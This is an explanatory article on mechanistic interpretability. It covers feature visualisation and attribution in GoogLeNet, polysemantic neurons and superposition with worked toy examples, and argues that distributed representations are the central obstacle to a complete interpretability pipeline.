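# Toward complete interpretability of deep networks: the problem of identifying distributed representations

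## What would a complete interpretability pipeline do, and what did the 2018 proposal supply?

A deep neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose settings, called weights, come from training on examples rather than from a programmer. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain how a network turns its inputs into outputs. Its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, aims to specify a network's whole computation, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode, according to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024).

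Networks often represent a single idea, such as "floppy ear", as a pattern across several neurons that also help represent other ideas. Over several years, researchers pursuing complete interpretability came to see these distributed representations as the central difficulty. Why they are an obstacle depends on what a full explanation would include, and on how far Chris Olah and his colleagues at Google had got toward one by 2018.

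### Layers, neurons, channels and gradients

Olah's group worked mostly on GoogLeNet, an image classifier that later papers call InceptionV1. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes its design. The network takes a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, passes it through 22 layers and returns a score for each of 1,000 fine-grained classes, including separate ones for the Siberian husky and the Eskimo dog.

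A layer is one stage of the computation and consists of neurons. Each neuron multiplies numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products, and replaces a negative total with zero (a step called ReLU). The result is the neuron's activation on that picture.

Image networks run the same detector, with the same weights, at every position in the picture. The copies of one detector make up a channel. A layer's activations therefore form an array with two axes for position and a third for the channel. The layer that Olah's group calls mixed4d has 14 by 14 positions and 528 channels, for a total of 103,488 neurons.

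The last term, the gradient, is the rate at which one number in the network changes as another rises slightly. If raising a neuron's activation by 0.01 raises the score for "labrador retriever" by 0.005, the gradient of the score with respect to that neuron is 0.5. Training depends on gradients, so the software used to train networks already computes them quickly.

### The four stages

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) divides reverse engineering a network into three steps: decompose it into components, form hypotheses about what the components do, and check the hypotheses. The cycle then repeats with a better decomposition. In the second step, a description of a component can cover what activates it, what its activation causes, or preferably both. Because these two kinds of description require different methods, it is easier to treat them as separate stages, making four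 in total.

Decomposing means choosing the units of the explanation. Neurons are the obvious candidates, but channels or groups of neurons would also work. Ideally, each unit matches one feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents and may use. Describing means finding out what each unit responds to, such as floppy ears or fur. Tracing means following how the units affect one another, from the pixels to the final score. It could show, for example, that curve detectors fed the ear detector, which raised the score for "labrador retriever".

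To validate the account, researchers derive predictions from it and test them on the network. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this for a family of neurons they took to be curve detectors. They drew artificial curves at many angles and checked that each neuron fired only for curves near its own angle. They also set the weights of a new detector by hand, following their account of how the original worked, and it behaved much like the original.

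A complete pipeline is a chain of methods that does all four things for every part of the network that matters, on any input. It is also called end-to-end interpretability, though the forum post *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* uses that phrase to mean training an AI assistant to answer questions about a model's internals. The order of the stages matters because a bad choice of units at the start leads to bad descriptions, and without clear descriptions nobody can trace how the units interact.

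### Describing a unit by building its favourite picture

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) worked on the describing stage in *Feature Visualization*. Their procedure starts by running an image of random noise through the network. It then computes the gradient of the activation of the neuron under study with respect to every pixel, shifts each pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats the process with the new image. The pictures in the article took 2,560 iterations.

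An optimised picture contains only what raised the neuron's activation. Searching a collection of photographs for those that activate the neuron most is simpler, but photographs mix the causes of the activation with things that merely accompany them. If the top twenty photographs all show dogs on grass, the neuron might be responding to the fur, the snout or the lawn.

The same loop can serve other targets, depending on which number it tries to raise:

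- the activation of one neuron, at one position;
- the activations of a whole channel, at all positions (most pictures in the article came from this one);
- the squared activations of an entire layer, which shows what the layer responds to in general and gave the psychedelic DeepDream images of 2015;
- the score for an output class.

A picture of a class can be optimised to raise either the class's raw score, called its logit, or its probability. The network's last step turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Optimising the logit gave better pictures. The standard explanation is that the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to make all the other classes less likely, but this explanation is uncertain. It may simply be harder to optimise through the last step.

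The loop described so far fails because it produces an image full of fine-grained noise that excites the neuron strongly but never occurs in real life. Part of the cause seems to be the layers that shrink the picture, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. The optimiser therefore needs a constraint, or regulariser, that keeps the image close to natural ones. One kind penalises fine detail, for instance by blurring the image at each step, but this also discourages real edges. Another shifts, rotates and rescales the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that still excite the neuron after small movements can build up. The strongest kind uses a second model that has learned what photographs look like. It gives the most realistic pictures but makes it hard to tell what came from the network under study and what came from the second model. The article's own pictures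 used random transformations and a change of coordinates that makes fine detail form more slowly.

A single picture can also mislead by showing one side of what a neuron responds to. To get around this the authors produced several pictures at once and added a term to the objective that rewards them for differing. For each picture $p$ they computed a matrix $G_p$ that records how strongly each pair of channels fires together,

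$$G_{ij}=\sum_{x,y} a_{x,y,i}\,a_{x,y,j},$$

where $a_{x,y,i}$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $(x,y)$. The diversity term is then the negative of the similarity between these matrices, summed over all pairs of pictures:

$$C=-\sum_{p}\sum_{q\neq p}\frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_p)\cdot \mathrm{vec}(G_q)}{\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_p)\rVert\,\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_q)\rVert}.$$

The diversity term helped to interpret one channel in the layer mixed4a. Without the term, the picture had eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the channel detected the tops of dogs' heads. With it, some pictures lacked the eyes and one had upward curves, so fur texture became the better guess. Photographs supported this guess, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. However, because the term pushes the pictures to differ, it can also put unrelated things into them. *Open Problems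 in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists the general technique of generating such pictures among three common ways of describing units, each of which has several known problems.

### Estimating how much a unit contributed

None of this connects the neuron to what the network decides. For that Olah turned to attribution, an estimate of how much one unit contributed to another unit or to the output on a given input. Olah, Satyanarayan, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, put the two techniques together, and they chose about the simplest form of attribution there is. Multiply the unit's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to it:

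$$\text{attribution}_i = a_i \times \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i}.$$

Suppose three detectors affect the labrador score $y$. The floppy-ear detector has activation 3 and gradient 0.5, so its attribution is 1.5. A snout detector with activation 4 and gradient 0.2 has attribution 0.8. A pointed-ear detector with activation 1 and gradient −0.6 has attribution −0.6, which counts as evidence against a labrador. The attribution of any group of neurons is the sum of their individual attributions, so these three together contribute 1.7.

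If the score is a weighted sum of the three activations, these figures are exact, and switching off the floppy-ear detector would lower the score by 1.5. Otherwise they are estimates that assume the current slope holds all the way down to zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a function for which this assumption fails, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the formula gives $x$ no credit, even though $x$ is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0. This is called gradient saturation, and *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) notes that it can leave even important features with an attribution of zero.

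Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a remedy, integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the straight path from a neutral starting point to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two. On the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives the right answer of 1. Olah's group knew this work but kept the simple version. They wrote that their subject was what one could build on top of attribution, and that a better method could replace theirs later.

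### The labrador's ear

The demonstration in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* starts with a photograph that GoogLeNet recognises as a labrador retriever. The first tool, the semantic dictionary, pairs each neuron's activation with that neuron's feature visualisation and sorts the pairs by activation strength. A researcher then sees pictures of a floppy ear, a snout and some fur, rather than learning only that "neuron 538 fired a little bit", as Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) put it in an accompanying blog post. The article uses pictures rather than words as labels because words lose detail. For example, GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to respond to different levels of droopiness, ear lengths and surroundings.

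One can trace how the detected ear affected the classification by multiplying each activation in a layer by its gradient. In mixed4d, this gives 103,488 contributions to the labrador score, too many to read individually. Spatial attribution adds them up over the channels to get a total for each of the 196 positions. The result is a heat map of where in the picture the evidence came from, similar to earlier saliency maps over pixels but based on what the layer detected at each position. Channel attribution instead adds up the contributions over the positions to get a total for each of the 528 channels. It can show that the floppy-ear detector supported "labrador retriever", but not where the ear was.

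The same calculation works between two hidden layers as well as between a hidden layer and the output. In the interface, users can click on the ear channel to see which channels in earlier layers contributed to it most and which channels in later layers it supports. This layer-to-layer attribution is the closest the article comes to the tracing stage.

Even 528 channels are a lot to look at, and many of them fire together. The authors therefore looked for groups. They flattened the block of activations into a table with 196 rows for the positions and 528 columns for the channels, call it $A$, and applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table as the product of two smaller ones:

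$$A \approx WH, \qquad W,H \ge 0.$$

With six groups, for example, $W$ has 196 rows and 6 columns and records how strongly each group is present at each position. $H$ has 6 rows and 528 columns and records which channels make up each group. Together, their 4,344 numbers approximate the original 103,488. Neither matrix can have negative entries, which suits a network whose activations are never negative. This constraint makes the approximation somewhat worse, but in the authors' experience the groups then seemed more independent and more meaningful.

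| Way of cutting up mixed4d | Number of units | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 103,488 | Too many for anyone to read |
| Positions | 196 | Mixes all the detectors at one place |
| Channels | 528 | Loses the place |
| Factorised groups | A handful | Loses whatever the groups fail to rebuild, and holds for one image only |

Researchers can choose which quantity the factorisation reconstructs. Factorising the activations favours what the network detected, while factorising the attributions favours what caused the current output. The 2018 proposal also included a method intended to make the groups in one layer fit together with those in the next, though its authors expected another method to replace it.

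For a complete pipeline, the limitation in the last cell of the table is the serious one, because the groups explain only one image. The article states that reusing them on another image would not be effective and that each image needs its own set. A group that contains the labrador's ear in one image has no fixed counterpart in another, so there is no stable list of parts that one could describe once and whose interactions one could trace. The article calls other people's work on directions that keep their meaning across images exciting, but does not supply any such directions.

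The 2018 proposal also supplies little for the validating stage. Its interfaces display an estimate that the ear detector raised the labrador score, but it reports no experiment that switched the detector off to see whether the score fell.

### What the authors conceded

Olah's group called their interfaces speculative and ended the article by discussing whether to trust them. One of their two worries was whether a neuron means roughly the same thing from image to image, and whether feature visualisation shows that meaning accurately. Every semantic dictionary depends on both. Their earlier study of GoogLeNet had persuaded them that many of its neurons correspond to meaningful ideas. But they had picked GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, and they did not know why, so the evidence comes from a favourable case.

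Even GoogLeNet has neurons that respond to a mixture of things. The 2017 article gives the example of unit 55 in layer mixed4e, whose pictures showed cats, foxes and cars when the diversity term was used. No single label fits such a polysemantic neuron. The 2018 article suggests that an interface could either display all of the neuron's meanings or "rotate" the dictionary by using other combinations of neurons as its entries.

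Rotating is the more interesting idea because it would repair the units themselves, but it requires knowing which directions to rotate to. A combination of neurons corresponds to a direction in activation space, which has one axis for each neuron in a layer, and there are infinitely many directions. A few months earlier, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote that they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions" and did not know whether particularly meaningful ones exist. The 2018 article does not retract this, and factorising one image at a time seems to be a way of working around the problem. Groupings of this general kind do seem useful. In the experiments of *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), people found features derived from patterns over many neurons significantly easier to interpret than single neurons, especially in the deepest layers.

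The other worry was whether attribution makes sense at all. When an output depends on several units jointly, there may be no fact about how much each contributed. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the inputs go from 0 to $x_1=1$ and $x_2=3$. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because it is smaller throughout. An older method from economics raises the inputs one at a time, averages over the possible orders and gives each input half the credit. They thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. A labrador score that requires both an ear and a snout would raise the same problem.

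Olah and his 2018 co-authors replied that attribution between neighbouring layers is reliable because the relation between those layers is essentially linear. They did not think the problem dominated over longer distances, because attribution from high-level features to the output had looked much more consistent to them than attribution to the input. The first claim is an argument about how the network works, while the second rests on their experience, without measurements to support it.

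Neither article calls distributed representation the main obstacle to understanding networks. The 2017 article cites mixed neurons as evidence that neurons "are not necessarily the right semantic units", but it lists the search for better units as one open issue alongside how neurons interact and how to show every side of a feature. The 2018 article treats the choice of units mainly as a decision about interface design, where the pressing concern is how much information a person can take in. In 2020, however, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues called polysemantic neurons "a major challenge for the circuits agenda", their programme of reading algorithms off a network's weights. In May 2023, Olah wrote in an informal note, *Interpretability Dreams*, that his group's research was focused on superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

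## What does it mean for a representation to be partially distributed?

In a local code, the opposite of a distributed representation, each neuron represents one thing by itself. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, calls the idea that single neurons match understandable variables the "local representation" hypothesis. He adds that some neurons seem to encode specific concepts, while many others have no clear meaning. In a partially distributed representation like this, some neurons are meaningful alone, but many features occupy small, overlapping groups of neurons.

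This description covers several arrangements, and some are much harder to untangle than others.

### Composition and superposition

In *Distributed Representations*, an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, Olah (2023) argued that people use "distributed" to mean two different things. His examples come from a 1989 neuroscience paper by Thorpe and use neurons that are either on or off. Suppose the neurons must represent four shapes in four colours, or sixteen possible objects.

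A local code uses sixteen neurons to represent sixteen objects, one for each. Although this takes many neurons, it lets a neuron in the next layer respond to any set of objects just by weighting its inputs. That neuron can even respond to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles or white circles.

A compositional code uses eight neurons, one for each colour and one for each shape. A black circle activates two of them, so its representation is distributed, but each neuron still has a single meaning. However, a later neuron can no longer respond only to black circles and white triangles, because any weights that make it respond to both also make it respond to black triangles or white circles.

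A dense code needs only four neurons, because four on-off neurons have sixteen possible patterns, one for each object. Single neurons no longer have a specific meaning, and a later neuron generally cannot select a colour or a shape. This is the most extreme form of superposition, because only four neurons represent sixteen features, each of which is a whole object.

Composition and superposition use the same limited set of activation patterns, so more of one leaves less room for the other. Ten on-off neurons have 1,024 possible patterns. Ten features that combine freely use all of these, because each subset of features needs its own pattern. If no two features ever occur together, the same neurons can represent up to 1,024 features, although recovering them requires a nonlinear step.

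Most real features fall between these extremes. They are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, and many of them rarely occur together. Because a code doesn't need to represent combinations that almost never occur, it can represent extra features instead. Thorpe's mixed example is probably the simplest illustration of a partially distributed code. In it, neurons A and B together represent green, D and E together represent square, and each neuron also helps to represent a few other colours or shapes. Olah interprets this as composition between colours and shapes, with superposition among the colours and among the shapes.

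Composition makes a network easier to understand, because a small number of features can explain a vast number of combinations. With superposition, the network has more features than neurons.

### Mixed neurons without superposition

A polysemantic neuron is weaker evidence of superposition than it looks, because rotating a code can also make neurons polysemantic. Suppose a layer has two neurons, one for floppy ears and one for wheels, and we rotate the code by 45 degrees. Before the ReLU, where activations can be negative, an ear now produces the activations (0.707, 0.707) and a wheel produces (−0.707, 0.707). Both neurons respond to both features, but the rotation loses no information. We can still read the ear feature by multiplying each activation by 0.707 and adding the results, which gives 1 for an ear and 0 for a wheel.

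The two directions are still perpendicular, so the features do not interfere. Interference is the false signal that one feature adds to the reading of another when their directions overlap. For this reason, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by the feature directions rather than by the neurons. The directions must overlap, and a single decoder must still be able to recover each feature's value to a chosen accuracy. A rotated code does not meet the overlap condition, even if each neuron responds to several features.

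In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) suggest that the activation function can cause features to line up with neurons. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions and may push features toward them. A word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in a language model, doesn't pass through such a function. One could rotate all the embeddings and undo the rotation in the next weights without changing the network's output, so there is no reason to expect a single coordinate of an embedding to mean anything.

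Even with a ReLU, neurons can be mixed for reasons other than crowding. The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives several:

- Two features that usually occur together may share one neuron.
- Training may stop at a solution that works well but mixes features for no good reason.
- The task itself may call for mixing. A small network can multiply $x$ by $y$ by approximating the squares of $x+y$ and $x-y$, whose difference is $4xy$. Its neurons then respond to both inputs, although there are only two features to store.

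Shi and colleagues also describe 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with at least as many neurons as features. In these networks, the random starting weights can put several features on the same neuron, and some training penalties keep them there even though other neurons are free.

### Are neurons more meaningful than random directions?

If features line up with neurons, neurons should be easier to interpret than random directions in activation space. The best-known early tests of this gave opposite results.

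In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found the held-out images that most activated a neuron in a high layer and looked for what those images had in common. They then did the same for a random weighted sum of all the layer's neurons. They tested a handwritten-digit network and AlexNet, a photograph classifier from 2012. The images for random sums seemed to share themes just as often, and the team concluded that there was "no distinction" between single units and random combinations of them. However, they judged the images by eye and did not count anything.

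Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the eye with a score. They assembled a collection of images with labels for objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each channel (the "units" of their paper), they marked the places where its activation was in its top 0.5 per cent. They then measured how well the marked area matched each labelled concept:

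$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\text{area in both the marked region and the concept}}{\text{area in either one}}.$$

A channel counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeded 0.04, and a layer's result was the number of different concepts detected. In an AlexNet trained to recognise places, randomly rotating the activations of the last convolutional layer, which has 256 channels, reduced this number by 80 per cent. Partial rotations gave counts in between. The rotation removed no information, since the rest of the network could undo it and give the same answers.

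*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer article on the method, found that for most concepts, the best single channel matched the concept better than the best direction from the rotated set did. The follow-up, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), reported many interpretable units in newer networks, including some networks trained without labels.

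Both results can be right because the tests measured different things. A person can find a theme in the top images of a random direction even if that direction doesn't detect any one concept well. The 2017 count is the better evidence on whether neuron axes are special, and it indicates that they are, at least in that layer.

Network Dissection does not show that each neuron has one meaning. It kept only the best label for each channel, so a channel that detected both dogs and wheels would count as a detector for one concept. It also used only the strongest activations. Bau and colleagues expected interior layers to be "partially nonlocal" and noted that a concept often matches a combination of several units.

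A partially distributed code would also lose most of its detectors under rotation. If a feature is spread equally over three neurons, its direction has a cosine of 0.58 with each of them, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A random direction among 256 neurons typically has a cosine of only about 0.06 with any given feature. Individual neurons can therefore easily outperform random directions as detectors, even when each feature is spread over a few neurons. Neither study searched for the best combination of neurons for each concept.

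Other early work found clearly mixed neurons, like Olah's GoogLeNet neuron for cats, foxes and cars. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reported that neurons in the later hidden layers of an image network tended to respond to a variety of concepts. Optimising an image to activate one of these neurons produced a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub, whatever the starting image.

### Five features in two dimensions

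A small example shows what superposition costs. Put five features in a layer with two dimensions, with their directions 72 degrees apart, like the spokes of a regular pentagon. To read a feature, project the layer's activation onto that feature's direction. If only feature 1 is on, at strength 1, the five readings are the cosines of the angles between the directions:

$$1,\quad 0.309,\quad -0.809,\quad -0.809,\quad 0.309.$$

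Only the first reading should be nonzero. A ReLU removes the negative readings. Adding a bias of −0.309 to every reading before the ReLU also removes the small positive ones, leaving 0.691 for feature 1 and exactly zero for the rest. Multiplying by 1.447 brings feature 1 back to 1. So two dimensions can store five features without confusion, as long as only one is on at a time.

With two features on, the result depends on which two.

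| Features on | Readings for features 1 to 5 | After the bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309 | 0.691, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.309, 1.309, −0.5, −1.618, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.191, 0.618, 0.191, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.309, 0, 0, 0 |

Neighbouring features 1 and 2 only increase each other's readings when both are present. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, uses this pair to illustrate interference that a network could tolerate. When features 1 and 3 are present instead, the reading for feature 2 is 0.618, while the reading for feature 1 is only 0.191. After the ReLU, the decoder reports feature 2 and misses features 1 and 3. Adding directions 1 and 3 gives exactly the same point in activation space as feature 2 alone at strength 0.618, so if features can have any strength, no decoder could distinguish the two cases from this layer's activations.

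Sparsity matters because features interfere with each other only when two or more are on together. If each of the five features is independently on 5 per cent of the time, this happens in about 2.3 per cent of inputs. At 1 per cent the figure is 0.1 per cent, but if each feature is on half the time it is 81 per cent. When features are sparse, the network can therefore represent three extra features with interference on only a small fraction of inputs.

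### What small networks learn

The pentagon is not just a drawing. Elhage and colleagues found it in a network they trained. They generated artificial inputs $x$ in which each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A network then had to squeeze these features into fewer dimensions and rebuild them:

$$\hat{x}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b).$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimised the squared error $\sum_i I_i(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The set-up did not require the directions to overlap. The researchers had made the features themselves, so they could see exactly what the network did with them.

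With twenty features of decreasing importance and five dimensions, a version without the ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the others. The ReLU version did the same when every feature was always on. As the features became sparser, the ReLU version began to store more than five by letting their directions overlap, starting with the less important ones. A larger version with eighty features and twenty dimensions behaved similarly.

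The ReLU makes this difference because without it every overlap adds error, whether the interference is positive or negative, and storing an extra feature is never worth it. With the ReLU, negative interference adds no error when only one feature is on. The smallest case is two features pointing in opposite directions in one dimension. Shi and colleagues calculate the expected squared error for features that are either on or off, each on with probability $p$. Storing one feature and always reporting zero for the other gives an error of $p$. Storing both gives an error of $2p^2$, because the decoder fails only when both are on. Storing both is therefore better whenever $p$ is below one half, and at 5 per cent it cuts the error from 0.05 to 0.005.

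Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks on this two-feature case for each combination of sparsity and importance. The networks either dropped the second feature, gave it the whole dimension or stored it opposite the first, and the outcome changed abruptly as sparsity and importance varied.

They also measured how much of a dimension each feature got:

$$D_i=\frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat{W}_i\cdot W_j)^2},$$

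where $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $\hat{W}_i$ is the same direction scaled to length 1. For the pentagon, the denominator is the sum of the squares of the five readings above, 2.5, so each feature gets two fifths of a dimension. In a network with 400 equally important features and thirty dimensions, the values clustered at such fractions: one half for opposite pairs, two thirds for triangles, three quarters for tetrahedra.

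The authors thought this geometry might be "too elegant to be true" and at least partly a quirk of their model. Their features were independent, but real features are correlated and differ in how often they occur. Making one feature in the pentagon rarer moved the other features' directions toward its own, until the network abruptly stopped representing it and arranged the remaining four in two opposite pairs. The authors considered it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks. The experiments do show that training can produce superposition without anyone building it in, which the authors believed nobody had unambiguously demonstrated before.

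### How wide does a layer have to be?

The pentagon fails when two features are on at once, but larger layers can do much better because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The layer is limited by how many features are on at once, usually written $k$, and by how it reads them back. Let $n$ be the total number of features and $d$ the width of the layer.

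Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, studied the case where one fixed linear map has to recover all $n$ values, to within an error $\varepsilon$, whichever $k$ features are on. They proved that, for a fixed $\varepsilon$, a width of order

$$d\approx k^2\log n$$

is enough, and that no arrangement can do with much less than order $k^2$. The argument for the first part is short. If every pair of directions overlaps by less than $\varepsilon/k$, then $k$ active features add less than $\varepsilon$ of interference in total. Random directions achieve this, but their overlaps shrink only with the square root of the width, so overlaps $k$ times smaller require a layer $k^2$ times wider.

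The lower bound is harder to prove because the direction used to read a feature can differ from the direction used to store it. Garg and colleagues showed that if the layer is too narrow, any large set of features contains a pair that interferes. It follows that many features must interfere with some single feature at once, and that their interference adds up rather than cancelling.

A slower method needs much less room. Among all the feature strengths that would produce the observed activation, it finds the set with the smallest total size, which tends to have few nonzero entries. Results from compressed sensing, a field of mathematics from the 2000s, show that a width of order

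$$d\approx k\log(n/k)$$

is enough for exact recovery if the directions are suitable, as random ones usually are. Take a million features with a hundred on at once and ignore constant factors. The linear formula gives a width of about 138,000, while sparse optimisation gives about 900.

According to Garg and colleagues, adding a bias and a ReLU to each linear reading helps little. In the pentagon, a bias and a ReLU removed all the interference. The results differ because Garg and colleagues require the readout to work for every combination of $k$ features, while the toy networks only had to keep their average error low and could fail on rare combinations.

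A researcher can run a slow optimisation to recover features, but a neuron in the next layer can only take a weighted sum and apply its ReLU, so the linear bound is closer to the network's own limit. Shi and colleagues therefore warn that a feature may be in a layer even if a linear readout recovers it badly.

All these results assume known feature directions. Levine points out that nobody knows these directions in a trained network. Finding them is a separate problem, which researchers try to solve with sparse autoencoders.

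### What trained language models show

Elhage and colleagues reported that neurons with a single clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models. The forum post on polysemanticity cites a test in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations of the roughly 307,000 neurons in the language model GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 per cent. Some of the failures may be due to GPT-4 rather than the neurons, but it is hard to read that figure as support for a local code.

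The most direct evidence on small groups of neurons comes from a 2023 study by Gurnee and colleagues, which the same post summarises. They used sparse probing on several models from Pythia, a family of openly available language models. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the text, such as whether it is Python code, from a layer's activations. A sparse probe can use only a few neurons, so it shows how concentrated the information is. The representation looks local if one neuron predicts the property well, and partially distributed if it takes a handful of neurons together to do so.

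The study found that one network can be nearly local for some features and heavily distributed for others. Many neurons in the early layers responded to large collections of unrelated word sequences, but sparse combinations of these neurons recovered individual features cleanly. In the middle layers, some broader properties, including whether the text was Python code, seemed to have dedicated neurons. Weight statistics suggested that roughly the first quarter of the layers used much more superposition than the rest.

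The study leaves open whether the probed properties are features of the network. A researcher picks them in advance, and a probe can succeed on a property that the network does not represent separately. In Thorpe's local code, for example, a linear probe for "red" would work perfectly by adding up the neurons for red objects, even though the code has no feature for red. To show that a network uses a direction, researchers have to change the activation along it and see whether the network's behaviour changes.

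Probing results also do not prove superposition, since correlated features or a poor training solution could produce the same small groups of mixed neurons. According to the forum post, superposition probably causes a substantial share of the mixing in practice, but the post gives no concrete demonstration of the alternatives in a real model. There may also be features that do not correspond to single directions. Proving that a trained layer uses superposition would require recovering more features from it than it has dimensions, and labeling individual neurons cannot establish this, however many are labeled.

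## Why is this seen as the main obstacle to a complete pipeline?

Distributed representations are seen as the main obstacle because every later stage of the pipeline takes the units as given, and so can't compensate for a neuron with several meanings.

### How the other stages depend on the units

A description of a unit is only useful if it still holds on inputs nobody has checked. *Interpretability*, Olah's research prompt for Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for proposals, gives an example of how this can fail. If an auditor finds that a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, that looks like bias. But if a "wheel/female/tree" neuron excites a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron, the connection could link any of the first neuron's three meanings to any of the second's. Only one of those nine readings, "female" to "nurse", is the bias the auditor is looking for, and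 listing every meaning of both neurons doesn't settle which reading is right.

Tracing has the same weakness, because attribution has to give its credit to something. Take two neurons with activations $a_1$ and $a_2$, before any ReLU, so that negative values can occur. The network stores feature 1 along the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and feature 2 along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, and the output reads only feature 1:

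$$y=\frac{a_1+a_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

The gradient with respect to each neuron is $1/\sqrt2$. If feature 1 stays at strength 1 and feature 2 has strength $s$, the activations are $(1+s)/\sqrt2$ and $(1-s)/\sqrt2$. Activation times gradient then gives the neurons credits of $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$.

| Strength of feature 2 | Credit to neuron 1 | Credit to neuron 2 | Credit to feature 1 | Credit to feature 2 |
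|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 in every row, and feature 2 has no effect on it. But feature 2 determines how much credit is assigned to each neuron, and in the last row neuron 2 even looks like evidence against the output.

A better attribution method wouldn't help, because the output is a weighted sum and these figures are already exact. Integrated gradients gives the same figures from a baseline of zero. Switching neurons off creates a new problem. When only feature 1 is present, setting neuron 1 to zero halves the output, but it also gives feature 2 a reading of −0.5, although the input doesn't contain feature 2. Any later neuron that takes feature 2 as input will respond to that reading.

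*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes the same problem. It tests whether parts of a hidden layer play the roles of variables in a simpler explanation. On a small network, the test was negative along the neuron axes. After a change of axes, however, the first hidden dimension equalled the first input and the second equalled the second input. The paper calls the negative conclusion "spurious" because the original axes were an arbitrary choice.

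A rotation fixes both examples because the layer has as many neurons as features. Superposition is harder because credit can be ambiguous even between features. In the pentagon, for instance, features 1 and 3 together produce the same activations as feature 2 alone at strength 0.618. If the output is the projection onto feature 2's direction, it equals 0.618 either way. Attribution could credit all of that to feature 2 or 0.309 each to features 1 and 3, so it can't determine which features were present.

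A more general reason is that a network has too many possible states to examine one by one. If each of the 528 channels in mixed4d is simply on or off at one position, together they have about $10^{159}$ possible states. A researcher who can understand each channel separately needs only 528 descriptions, but if channels only make sense in pairs, there are 139,128 pairs to consider. This is why Olah wrote in 2023 that decomposing representations into independent components is "necessary to escape the curse of dimensionality", meaning the exponential growth of a space with its number of dimensions. The components don't have to be statistically independent for this. Ears and snouts usually appear together, but a researcher can still study them one at a time.

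A mistake about the units can also spread to later layers. One of the standards for fully understanding a network in Olah's 2021 prompt is a "proof by induction", which assumes that the account of every neuron in one layer is correct and then shows that the weights produce the features claimed for the next layer. InceptionV1 has a wheel detector that feeds a car detector, and the weights between them should be positive only at the bottom, where cars have wheels. This step is sound only if the wheel detector responds to nothing else. If it also fires for trees, the car detector may respond to some trees too, and the mistake carries over to every later check that relies on the car detector.

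Failed tests can reveal such mistakes. Researchers must then improve either the decomposition or the hypotheses about its parts, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. But a failed test doesn't show which of the two is wrong, and someone with a bad decomposition could revise the hypotheses many times before suspecting the decomposition.

### How the claim developed

The dependency argument shows that good units are necessary, but not that they are the hardest thing to get. Olah didn't make that stronger claim in 2021. In his prompt, he called scale the "main weakness" of the circuits approach and polysemanticity "another major challenge". The largest circuit anyone had reverse engineered at the time had about 50,000 parameters. Researchers had worked out about 30 per cent of InceptionV1's neurons, and no other modern network came close.

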